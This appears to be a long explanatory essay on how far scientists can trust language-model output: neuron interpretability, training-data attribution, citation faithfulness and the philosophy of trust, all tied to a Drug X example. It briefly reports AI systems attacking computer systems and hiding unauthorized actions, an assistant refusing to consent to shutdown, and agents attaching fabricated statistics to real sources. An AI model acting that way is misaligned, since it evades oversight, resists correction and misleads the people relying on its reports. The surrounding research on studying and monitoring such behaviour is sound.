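Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an American startup, argued that this was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of 15 October, Cammarata reinterprets the evidence for superposition, some of which he had found himself. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times,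 it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

On this view, a neuron that seems to have several meanings usually has a single meaning that has branched out. Cammarata mentions a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer to its design. When he retrained the network with ordinary later improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

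His evidence for language models is less developed. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his earlier project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

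These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between them. The blogger thezvi, who thinks highly of the essay, makes the same point. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, a new look at GPT-2 XL itself. Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the figure depends far more on what he accepts as one meaning.

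Cammarata acknowledges that the number of functions a neuron appears to have depends on how weak a response the auditor counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He asks readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

### What the November figures measure

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with more careful measurements on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. The group, which includes Cammarata, reports three figures that are easy to mistake for the share of the model that people understand.

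When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in every run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss started at 2.00, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. So for any one piece of text, most neurons hardly affect the average prediction. This helps anyone who wants a short explanation, but it doesn't show whether people can interpret the strong activations that remain. An average over ordinary text can also hide much worse predictions for a few tokens, which might include a percentage in a medical review.

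The 95% figure measures how well short descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, and a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because random text will rarely include closely related passages, such as one about Utah when the neuron responds to Colorado. The same accuracy is also less useful for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the second model correctly judges 95% of the passages that make it fire and 95% of those that don't. It would find 95 of the 100 but would also wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the passages it flagged would make the neuron fire.

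The simulation test is a stricter check of a description. The researchers removed a neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. They then replaced the neuron's activity, token by token, with values that a model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. If removing the neuron does 10 units of damage and the procedure could reverse at most 8, the simulation reverses 5.84, or 58% of the total. The description has captured much of what that neuron contributes when it is highly active, but the 73% does not measure how much of the whole model can be simulated.

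Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This required predicting how neurons would respond to new text, and it would be the hardest part of the study to get right with a vague description.

Neurons have a clear advantage in uniqueness, one of the three standards. Everyone who downloads the model finds the same neurons, whereas two autoencoders may produce different features. The descriptions of neurons are less fixed, as the history of the "cat and car" neuron shows. Completeness is harder to assess. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activity, where the descriptions work best, and they accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings. Like attribution graphs, the descriptions do not explain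 attention.

### Who has checked the claim?

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that networks are readable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* puts Goodfire's valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The November figures are the company's own and only a few weeks old. Outsiders can test them because the weights of the Qwen models are public and Goodfire has put an atlas of the neurons online.

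The best independent support comes from Arora and colleagues at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce. They found that circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features. They also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons in the instruction-tuned version of that model, and found small groups that represent steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing the activity of these groups changed the answer. This backs the claim that a few neurons account for most of the model's computation in a given task, but it does not test Goodfire's descriptions or its estimate that 90% of poles have one main function.

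Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has given the most substantial criticism. According to IBTimes UK, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He finds its definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of its examples still look like neurons with more than one. He also objects that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but cannot guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination, a problem that would remain even if every label were right. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

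Cammarata's essay offers a partial answer. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece that researchers place limits what its neighbours can be, and suggests that understanding the whole may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. He calls the more hopeful version of this idea highly speculative. Tigges and colleagues partly address the objection by describing neurons according to what activates them and how later neurons use their output, but they can only observe combinations that occur in the texts they study. Nanda worries about combinations that have not occurred yet, and understanding most of a network does not rule those out.

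### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic did more than any other company to develop methods for fully decomposing models into features and circuits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had substantially shifted its focus over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on descriptions of what a model is doing that need not start from its smallest components.

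Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what a model represented internally when it acted, and which parts of the context influenced its decision. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to answer these questions, so the company wants monitors that read activations directly.

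Lindsey does not claim that full decomposition is impossible, and the update is not a judgment of Cammarata's essay, which appeared late in the year the update describes. Still, two of the leading teams have turned to narrower problems, while Goodfire argues for mapping the whole network. Investigating an incident partly resembles what the co-author wants, since she too is asking what in the context led to a particular output. But a specialist team may spend weeks on a serious security incident, and nobody will do that for each percentage in a literature review.

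### What this means for the Drug X sentence

With a closed model, the co-author can only change the prompt and rerun it. A specialist working with an open model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could also rank the neurons by how much they influence the margin of "30" over "25", read their descriptions, and switch off the most influential ones.

Suppose 150 neurons alone preserve 85% of the margin, 10% remains without them, and many of their descriptions concern numbers the user supplied. The specialist then runs the conflicting prompt, in which the abstract reports 25% but the remark still says 30%, and the model writes "30". When she runs it again with the neurons for user-supplied numbers switched off, the model writes "25". This would be strong evidence that the remark can override the abstract in this model, and she could predict the model's answer for the next drug and check the prediction.

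Some of the margin would remain unexplained, the descriptions would fit some of the 150 neurons only loosely, and the co-author would probably not know why attention went to her remark instead of the abstract. So she would have good grounds to say that the remark helped produce the figure, but not that it was the only cause.

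## Can a generated claim be traced to its sources?

A specialist could switch off neurons in an open model to show that the co-author's remark made it more likely to write "30". That experiment would not show where the model learned to write about relapse rates, or whether any trial found a 30% reduction. Those questions concern the claim's provenance, the record of which documents or data it comes from. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution, which require quite different methods: contributive attribution finds the training documents that influenced a sentence, and corroborative attribution finds a document that supports it.

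### Training documents that shaped the answer

The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model twice, with and without the document, and compare the probabilities of "30". Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the output would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

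influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the document, *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on it, and *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of "30". The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, which give how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. *H* describes how sharply the loss on the whole training text curves around the final weights.

Suppose a model has only one weight. The slope of *f* is 0.5, the slope of the document's loss is −0.4, and the curvature is 2. The influence is then −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.10. It is positive because raising the weight makes both the document's text and "30" more probable. If the curvature were 20, the rest of the training text would constrain the weight more, and the influence would be only 0.01.

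The 0.10 is a rate relative to the weight of the whole training text. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a second copy of this document would add a thousandth of that weight and raise the probability of "30" from 0.40 to about 0.40004.

For a model with 52 billion weights, *H* would be a table with 2.7 billion trillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated *H* for models of that size with much smaller tables. They also had to compute the slopes for every candidate passage, which limited their search to a fraction of the training text.

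In one of their examples, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal, and one was about Anglican bishops in America. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Its theme was similar to the refusal's, though they shared little wording.

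Influence was also spread over many passages, so there may be no short list of documents that accounts for the "30". A passage's influence fell to almost nothing when it contained the key phrases in reverse order. A paper that reports "a 30% reduction in relapse with Drug X" might therefore contribute little to a generated sentence that begins with the drug's name.

These estimates answer the original question only loosely. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks, and earlier research found that the estimates match actual retraining poorly. They come closer to predicting how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the document slightly better while keeping its behaviour much the same. Grosse and colleagues tested their method against this predicted change and left open how well it captures what happens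 in training.

They also ignored the attention weights and every stage after pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained further after pretraining. But its accuracy test on language modelling covered a single stage of training and a model with only about 1.6 million weights in its attention and MLP blocks.

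### The same words in the training data

A simpler method is to search the training text for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, AI2, publishes their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

The program can find matches in the training text within seconds because engineers have already sorted every position in that text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The program takes the answer from a given word onwards, finds where it would belong in this sorted list, and compares it with the two neighbouring entries, one of which must contain the longest match. It repeats this from every word of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens, giving priority to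 long ones with rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

Suppose an OLMo model writes "Drug X reduced relapse by 30%" and the tool finds the same words in a health blog. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same sentence without the blog, for example because it had seen many paraphrases. Only a comparison with a model trained without the blog would show whether the blog made a difference. The blog could also be wrong about the drug.

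Matches are often fragments, too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives an example about the singer Celine Dion in which one match ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The two halves could come from different documents, and perhaps no matched document contains the whole claim.

The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source highly, because every new name broke the match. Paraphrasing prose would probably have the same effect.

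Even a good match may cover everything except the word in question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Part of that gap is expected, since a decision takes few words. In the Drug X sentence, the tool could easily match the stock medical phrasing but not the single number it surrounds.

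Both methods require the training documents, and influence functions also require the weights. Outsiders therefore cannot apply either method to a model with closed training data. They cannot identify the documents behind an answer or establish that the 2019 trial was missing from the training text. Searching the web is a poor substitute because today's web differs from the text the model was trained on. The developer could run the analysis privately, but others could not check its report.

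### How an assistant attaches a citation

Evidence for a claim can come from any document, so people can look for it even when a model's training data are closed. Many assistants search for evidence themselves and cite what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied this method in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, using Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations.

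Their software cut Wikipedia pages into 100-token pieces and added the page title to each. For every question, it picked the 30 pieces that shared the most distinctive words with the question. A second program reordered these by relevance and put the best five into the model's context. Command R+ then predicted which pieces were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and wrote it again with citations.

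The model generates the citation markers in the same loop as the rest of the text. It can draw on the five pieces when it generates each word, but it does not have to, and the marker after a sentence may not point to the piece that influenced it. Some other systems write the whole answer first and then search for supporting documents, so the cited documents cannot have influenced the answer.

The reference "(Author, 2019)" can therefore fail in several ways. The trial may not exist, it may exist but not report a 30% reduction, or it may report that reduction even though the model had already produced the figure without using the trial.

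### References to nothing

Early chatbots without a search tool often made up titles and authors. Search has reduced this problem but not ended it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them from 2025, cited in answers to research questions. Between 5 and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3 and 13% of all the cited addresses were also missing from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers classed these as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate.

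Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that has since disappeared, and that the archive never saved, also counts as hallucinated. The rates cover only web addresses, so they do not measure how often a model gets an author or a title wrong. Fabricated references in published papers are a separate problem, since a human author has also failed to remove them.

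Dead links are the easiest failure to correct automatically. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, and most worked.

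### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation's link may work even if the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions. A program paired each cited page with the sentences that cited it. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in each sentence. The table shows results for five of the models.

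| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For most of these models, readers would be wrong about half the time if they took the figure as confirmed because the link led to a page about Drug X and relapse. Newer models did not always do better, as the two versions of Opus show.

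When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. The models may also have made more detailed claims when they had more material, and such claims are harder to support. Either problem would make the models less reliable for literature reviews, which need many sources and precise figures.

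The exact rates depend on the scoring rules. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The researchers, who work for the consultancy PwC, checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. But *DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit, also found inaccurate citations, with accuracy of 40 to 68% in three AI search engines and 31 to 79% in the deep research systems it tested.

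In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated where such errors arise in three leading open-source research systems. Each system uses several models in sequence. One summarises search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. On 20 questions, they measured citation recall, which is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model.

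A true sentence without a citation also lowers recall, so low recall does not mean that the remaining sentences are false. In MS-Agent, almost all the errors the orchestrator introduced were in the citations rather than the content, and some references pointed to the system's own notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because its orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it. The co-author has reason to fear the same error with "30%".

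The models made few mistakes when they worked from one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts from single documents were faulty, compared with 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents. Telling the orchestrator in one sentence not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions. These figures also come from a language model acting as judge. Its verdicts on individual steps exactly matched those of human annotators for 76% of the 50 sentences the annotators checked.

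### Citations added after the model has settled

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a page that names Berlin. A model that takes the answer from the page and a model that answers from memory will produce the same sentence with the same citation. The second model's citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

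Since the two outputs look identical, the researchers needed a test to tell them apart. They took a short phrase from one of Command R+'s answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document, where it had no context and supported nothing. Then they asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it had apparently matched words instead of using information.

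When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12% of the cases where it repeated the phrase. The rate was 57% for documents the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The 57% is the share of traps that worked, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. Because the traps produce wrong citations, they offer only indirect evidence about correct citations that the model adds afterwards. The experiment also covers only one model from 2024, in a compressed version. It establishes that a citation can result from shallow word matching, but it does not measure how often this happens in today's assistants.

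Wallat and colleagues also suggest a test that fits the co-author's case better, though they did not run it. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should change either the model's statement or the source it relies on. The co-author could replace 30% with 25% in the retrieved abstract and ask the model to generate the paragraph again.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

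A citation usually points to a whole paper, and the reader has to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does more of this work. A language model first splits each paper into individual claims, and a second program finds the sentences that serve as evidence for them. When a user asks a question, the language model also splits the answer into claims and matches them with equivalent claims from the papers. The interface marks answer claims that have no match. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted, which ordinary citations cannot show.

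If the trial found fewer relapses but more side effects, for example, the Drug X sentence could have a good citation and still be one-sided. PaperTrail could list the missing result, but its matching is fallible. On biomedical abstracts, the extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

The team tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA. Each revised two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they used a simpler interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the model at an average of 3.68 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the simpler interface, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015).

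The researchers' lower trust did not lead them to edit more. The team measured reliance as 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer text, so 50 changes in a text of 200 words would give 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, and the difference was not significant. Many participants blamed the time limit of about 20 minutes, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process a new question. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

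The study suggests that giving busy researchers the evidence for each claim may make them more sceptical without making them change the text. It does not establish that the extra information was useless, because nobody assessed the quality of the edits, and leaving a correct sentence alone is sensible. The team also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because slow responses had kept them from using the system properly.

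### Tracing the Drug X sentence

Suppose an assistant searches the web and writes "Drug X reduced relapse by 30% (Author, 2019)" with a link. A co-author follows the link and finds the trial, whose patient counts show a 30% reduction. The reference exists and supports the sentence, so she can make the claim if the trial was sound.

She then runs the prompt 20 times with the abstract altered to give 25%. In 17 of the drafts, the model still writes "30%" and cites the trial. Something other than the abstract is evidently enough to produce the figure. The original abstract may still have contributed, since a model can reach the same answer in more than one way, but she can no longer assume that the figure came from the cited source.

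If the assistant runs on an OLMo model, the user can also search its training data. OLMoTrace might find "reduced relapse by 30%" in a paper about a different drug, while influence functions might rank a hundred other passages higher. The user would then have several possible explanations for why the model produced the claim, but no proof of any of them. None of this affects how well the claim is supported, because that depends on what happened to the patients in the trial.

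A faithful citation can also support a wrong figure. Suppose the model changes its figure every time she changes the abstract, so the citation is faithful. If the published abstract contains a misprint and the true reduction was 20%, the model will copy the mistake and cite its source correctly. She would have to read the trial's full results to discover the error.

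## Must scientists understand how a result was produced before they trust it?

A co-author who reads the full report of the 2019 trial still has not seen the patients. She relies on the trial's staff for the fact that 42 of the 200 people on Drug X relapsed, and she may be unable to follow the statistician's analysis. Scientists accept such results every day without knowing exactly how their colleagues produced them. If they are right to do so, it is not obvious why they should demand more from a language model.

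### Taking a colleague's word

The philosopher John Hardwig began the current debate about trust in science with papers published in 1985 and 1991. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) summarises his argument. When specialists divide up a study, no member of the group has all the evidence for the result, such as that a drug reduced relapse. Either only the group as a whole knows the result, or each member knows it by trusting her colleagues where she lacks evidence. Hardwig therefore called the members' trustworthiness "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

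Philosophers call this situation epistemic dependence. Sometimes it only saves time, as when the co-author accepts the result of a division she could redo herself. It is opaque when she lacks the expertise to check the work at all.

She needs the statistician to be honest as well as competent, and to make choices she would find acceptable. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt points out that researchers constantly weigh one risk against another. For example, cautious assumptions about patients who dropped out lower the risk of announcing a false benefit but raise the risk of missing a real one.

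Scientists do not give this trust blindly. Training, peer review and open criticism catch some mistakes, and researchers keep records so that others can check their work later. But these controls also depend on people, since a review is of little use if the reviewer did not read the paper carefully.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen accepts this picture of science and argues that AI does not fit into it. Her argument has four premises:

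1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check.
2. They can manage this dependence only by trusting people whom they can hold responsible.
3. AI systems cannot take responsibility, so scientists can rely on them but cannot trust them.
4. Many AI systems are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, so no person understands them well enough to take full responsibility for them either.

She concludes that the usual account of why scientists may depend on one another does not cover their dependence on these systems.

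Trust here has a moral meaning. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished it from reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. A colleague who invents data betrays his co-authors, whereas a climber whose rope breaks is only disappointed.

Ordinary instruments fit this account. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she can trust the people who designed it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers. With an opaque AI system, there is no such person to trust. The argument depends on a strong kind of opacity, which Boge calls "fundamental", in which nobody can know every relevant element. If the system were opaque only to its user, she could trust someone who did understand it.

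Koskinen concludes that there is a gap in philosophy. She does not claim that the results are wrong or that scientists should stop using them. She wrote mainly about simulations and programs that classify images, and mentioned language models only in passing.

### Does science need trust?

Most people accept that scientists depend on work they cannot check. In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that this dependence does not require trust. By Machery's definition, a scientist trusts a colleague's report if she assumes that the colleague has good reasons for it. She relies on the colleague if she assumes only that he can report on the basis of good reasons and tries to do so.

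Machery illustrates the difference with baseball. Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters ever, had a career batting average of .366, so even he failed more often than he succeeded. A manager who played Cobb relied on him to hit without assuming that he would. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from a stranger who is unsure of the way, then ask again when she meets someone else.

The distinction matters most when trust turns out to be a mistake. Machery quotes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had made up the data behind an apparently groundbreaking result. She had stopped reviewing his original data after the first exciting findings. In Machery's view, she can still work with others and rely on them if she has good evidence of their competence and intentions.

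This attitude is weaker than reliance in the usual sense, which includes expecting the source to be right. It would allow the co-author to treat the model's "30%" as possibly correct and look for the trial, much as the hiker asks a second person, but it would not justify printing the figure.

Machery writes about human colleagues, and his requirement that they *try* to have good reasons is hard to apply to a language model. The nearest equivalent may be what the model's training rewarded, which was not always the truth. So even if science can do without moral trust, scientists still need evidence that a model's output tends to be correct.

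### Who could answer for the system?

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) objects that Koskinen asks too much of a responsible person by requiring them to fully understand how the system reaches its output. Under Peters's weaker condition, developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

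Peters notes that parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often cannot explain why the child did it. He adds that researchers do not fully understand their own thinking, as Koskinen herself says. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own results. Peters also warns that such a strict standard could excuse AI companies from answering for their products.

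The parents' case doesn't fully support his argument. Parents who pay for a window their child broke have taken responsibility for the damage, but this gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says, and the co-author is looking for a reason to believe a figure. The researcher's case is harder to dismiss because it shows that full understanding cannot be the standard for responsibility, unless we accept that no one has ever been responsible for a scientific claim.

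Koskinen anticipated part of this reply. She argues that a researcher's thinking can remain hidden because the justification for her claim is public and separate from that thinking. The output of an opaque system may have no such justification. Peters answers that researchers often make up their reasons after the fact, and that explanation software can produce similar reasons for an AI system's output. But a reason produced afterwards can still be a good one if other people can assess it, and Koskinen's point depends on whether the public justification exists.

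Whether scientists must understand how a model produced a sentence before they trust it depends on the sentence. "Drug X reduced relapse by 30%" has a public justification if the trial exists and supports the claim, however the model produced it. But if a model processes 200 papers that nobody on the team has read and writes, "The literature as a whole suggests a modest benefit," the team may have nothing to assess except the sentence itself unless someone reads the papers.

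A chatbot's developers also only partly meet Peters's weaker condition. They can test the model and monitor its use, but they cannot foresee every task that scientists will give it, and they have probably never tested it on trials of this drug. Peters concedes that developers and scientists have not yet agreed on a framework for recording design choices, performance tests and audits. He also notes that many AI methods in science are transparent, and that simple ones often do as well as neural networks on structured data. This is useful to someone predicting relapse from patient records, but simple methods such as regression cannot do language tasks such as drafting a literature review.

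Another possibility is that the scientist and the AI system together form one extended agent, for which the scientist takes responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, whose view Koskinen discusses, require the human to notice when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she could easily miss a subtler mistake. The philosopher Andy Clark drops this requirement because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life, since historians, for example, do not accept recollections as evidence without question.

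In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the models themselves as agents, meaning systems that pursue goals related to knowledge without sustained human input and shape what people know. This definition deliberately leaves open whether the systems have justified beliefs. They want trust in such systems to depend on properties that people can verify, including competence and falsifiability. An agent in this sense can be useful without being able to answer for a mistake, so it does not supply the responsible party that Koskinen is looking for.

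### AlphaFold2 and a record of success

AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can fully describe what it learned in training. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's view. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it, provided that empirical tests have compellingly established its reliability for a given purpose and that trustworthy researchers carried out those tests adequately.

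On this view, the evaluators are still responsible, but for the quality of their tests, which they can understand completely, rather than for the network's inner workings. If they cheat, they betray the biologists who use their results.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already defended a similar view for computer simulations in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. As Koskinen describes it, scientists may rely on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. The evidence can come from four places:

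- verification and validation, which roughly means checking that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Koskinen agrees that this describes scientific practice well, but objects that it ignores responsibility. Ortmann's trustworthy evaluators go some way towards meeting that objection.

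Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past accuracy alone cannot justify belief in a neural network's reliability. Developers usually test a network on data of the same kind as its training data, and networks that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also common enough that even a large test set will miss many of them. Koskinen gives an extreme example of a weakness that an ordinary test set would not have revealed. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small colourful patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, no matter what else is in the picture.

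Scientists usually have more than a track record to justify trusting a tool. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not understand why their lenses magnified, but a physical process connected the telescope to the sky. With a simulation, people know the equations and the methods for solving them. Duede finds neither kind of support for neural networks. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on them, but says philosophers have not yet worked out what justifies it.

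Philosophers also disagree about whether a good track record can ever make it appropriate to trust an unexplainable system. Baron says it can, while Fan says opacity rules out such trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

AlphaFold's record is detailed enough for biologists to know some of its weaknesses. According to Berkeley Lab, about 10% of its highest-confidence predictions contain very substantial errors, which makes those parts unusable for work such as drug discovery. The predictions also did not account for other molecules that bind to a protein and change its shape. They are still very useful for broad comparisons of how proteins evolved. This fits Ortmann's view that a system is reliable for a purpose rather than in general.

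Even so, it is debatable whether an untested prediction counts as knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third. It draws on Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge need not be in any individual's head, which resembles Hardwig's suggestion that only the group knows. Song (2026) likewise attributes the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions to their connections with other scientific products and communities, rather than to a simple match with external objects.

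Biologists can reasonably use a neural network's prediction about a protein without understanding how the network reached it, provided others have tested the network on similar proteins and reported its failures. This holds whether or not the prediction counts as knowledge.

### Suggestions that someone will test

Opacity matters less if scientists use a neural network's output only as a source of ideas. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when they treat the output as a claim that needs justification, but not when the output leads them to a claim that they then justify in another way. Philosophers call these situations the context of justification and the context of discovery. Koskinen agrees, and limits her argument to the context of justification.

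In 2021, mathematicians who suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its algebraic properties trained a neural network to predict one of those properties from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time. The mathematicians identified the three measurements that mattered most to its predictions, proposed a relationship, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the corrected version. The network's results gave them a reason to look for the theorem, but the proof does not depend on the network.

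A language model could help the co-author in the same way by suggesting that Drug X works by reducing sensitivity to stress. If her team tests the idea in a new experiment, where the idea came from doesn't affect the result. But a literature review reports what others have found, so "Drug X reduced relapse by 30%" is already a claim when it appears in the draft.

Researchers who use a model for discovery also risk missing good suggestions that it never made, because later tests can only expose faults in the ones it did make. If the co-author asks the model for the relevant trials and it leaves out two that found no benefit, she can confirm every trial on the list and still publish a one-sided review.

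### From protein shapes to paragraphs

AlphaFold2 does one job, and an experiment can show whether its result is correct. A user may ask a chatbot for a summary, a statistical method and a joke in the same conversation, so anyone applying Ortmann's standard to a sentence about Drug X must first decide which track record is relevant.

Suppose a team checks 1,000 statements that a model wrote about medicine.

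| Kind of statement | Checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Figures from single trials | 100 | 59 | 59% |
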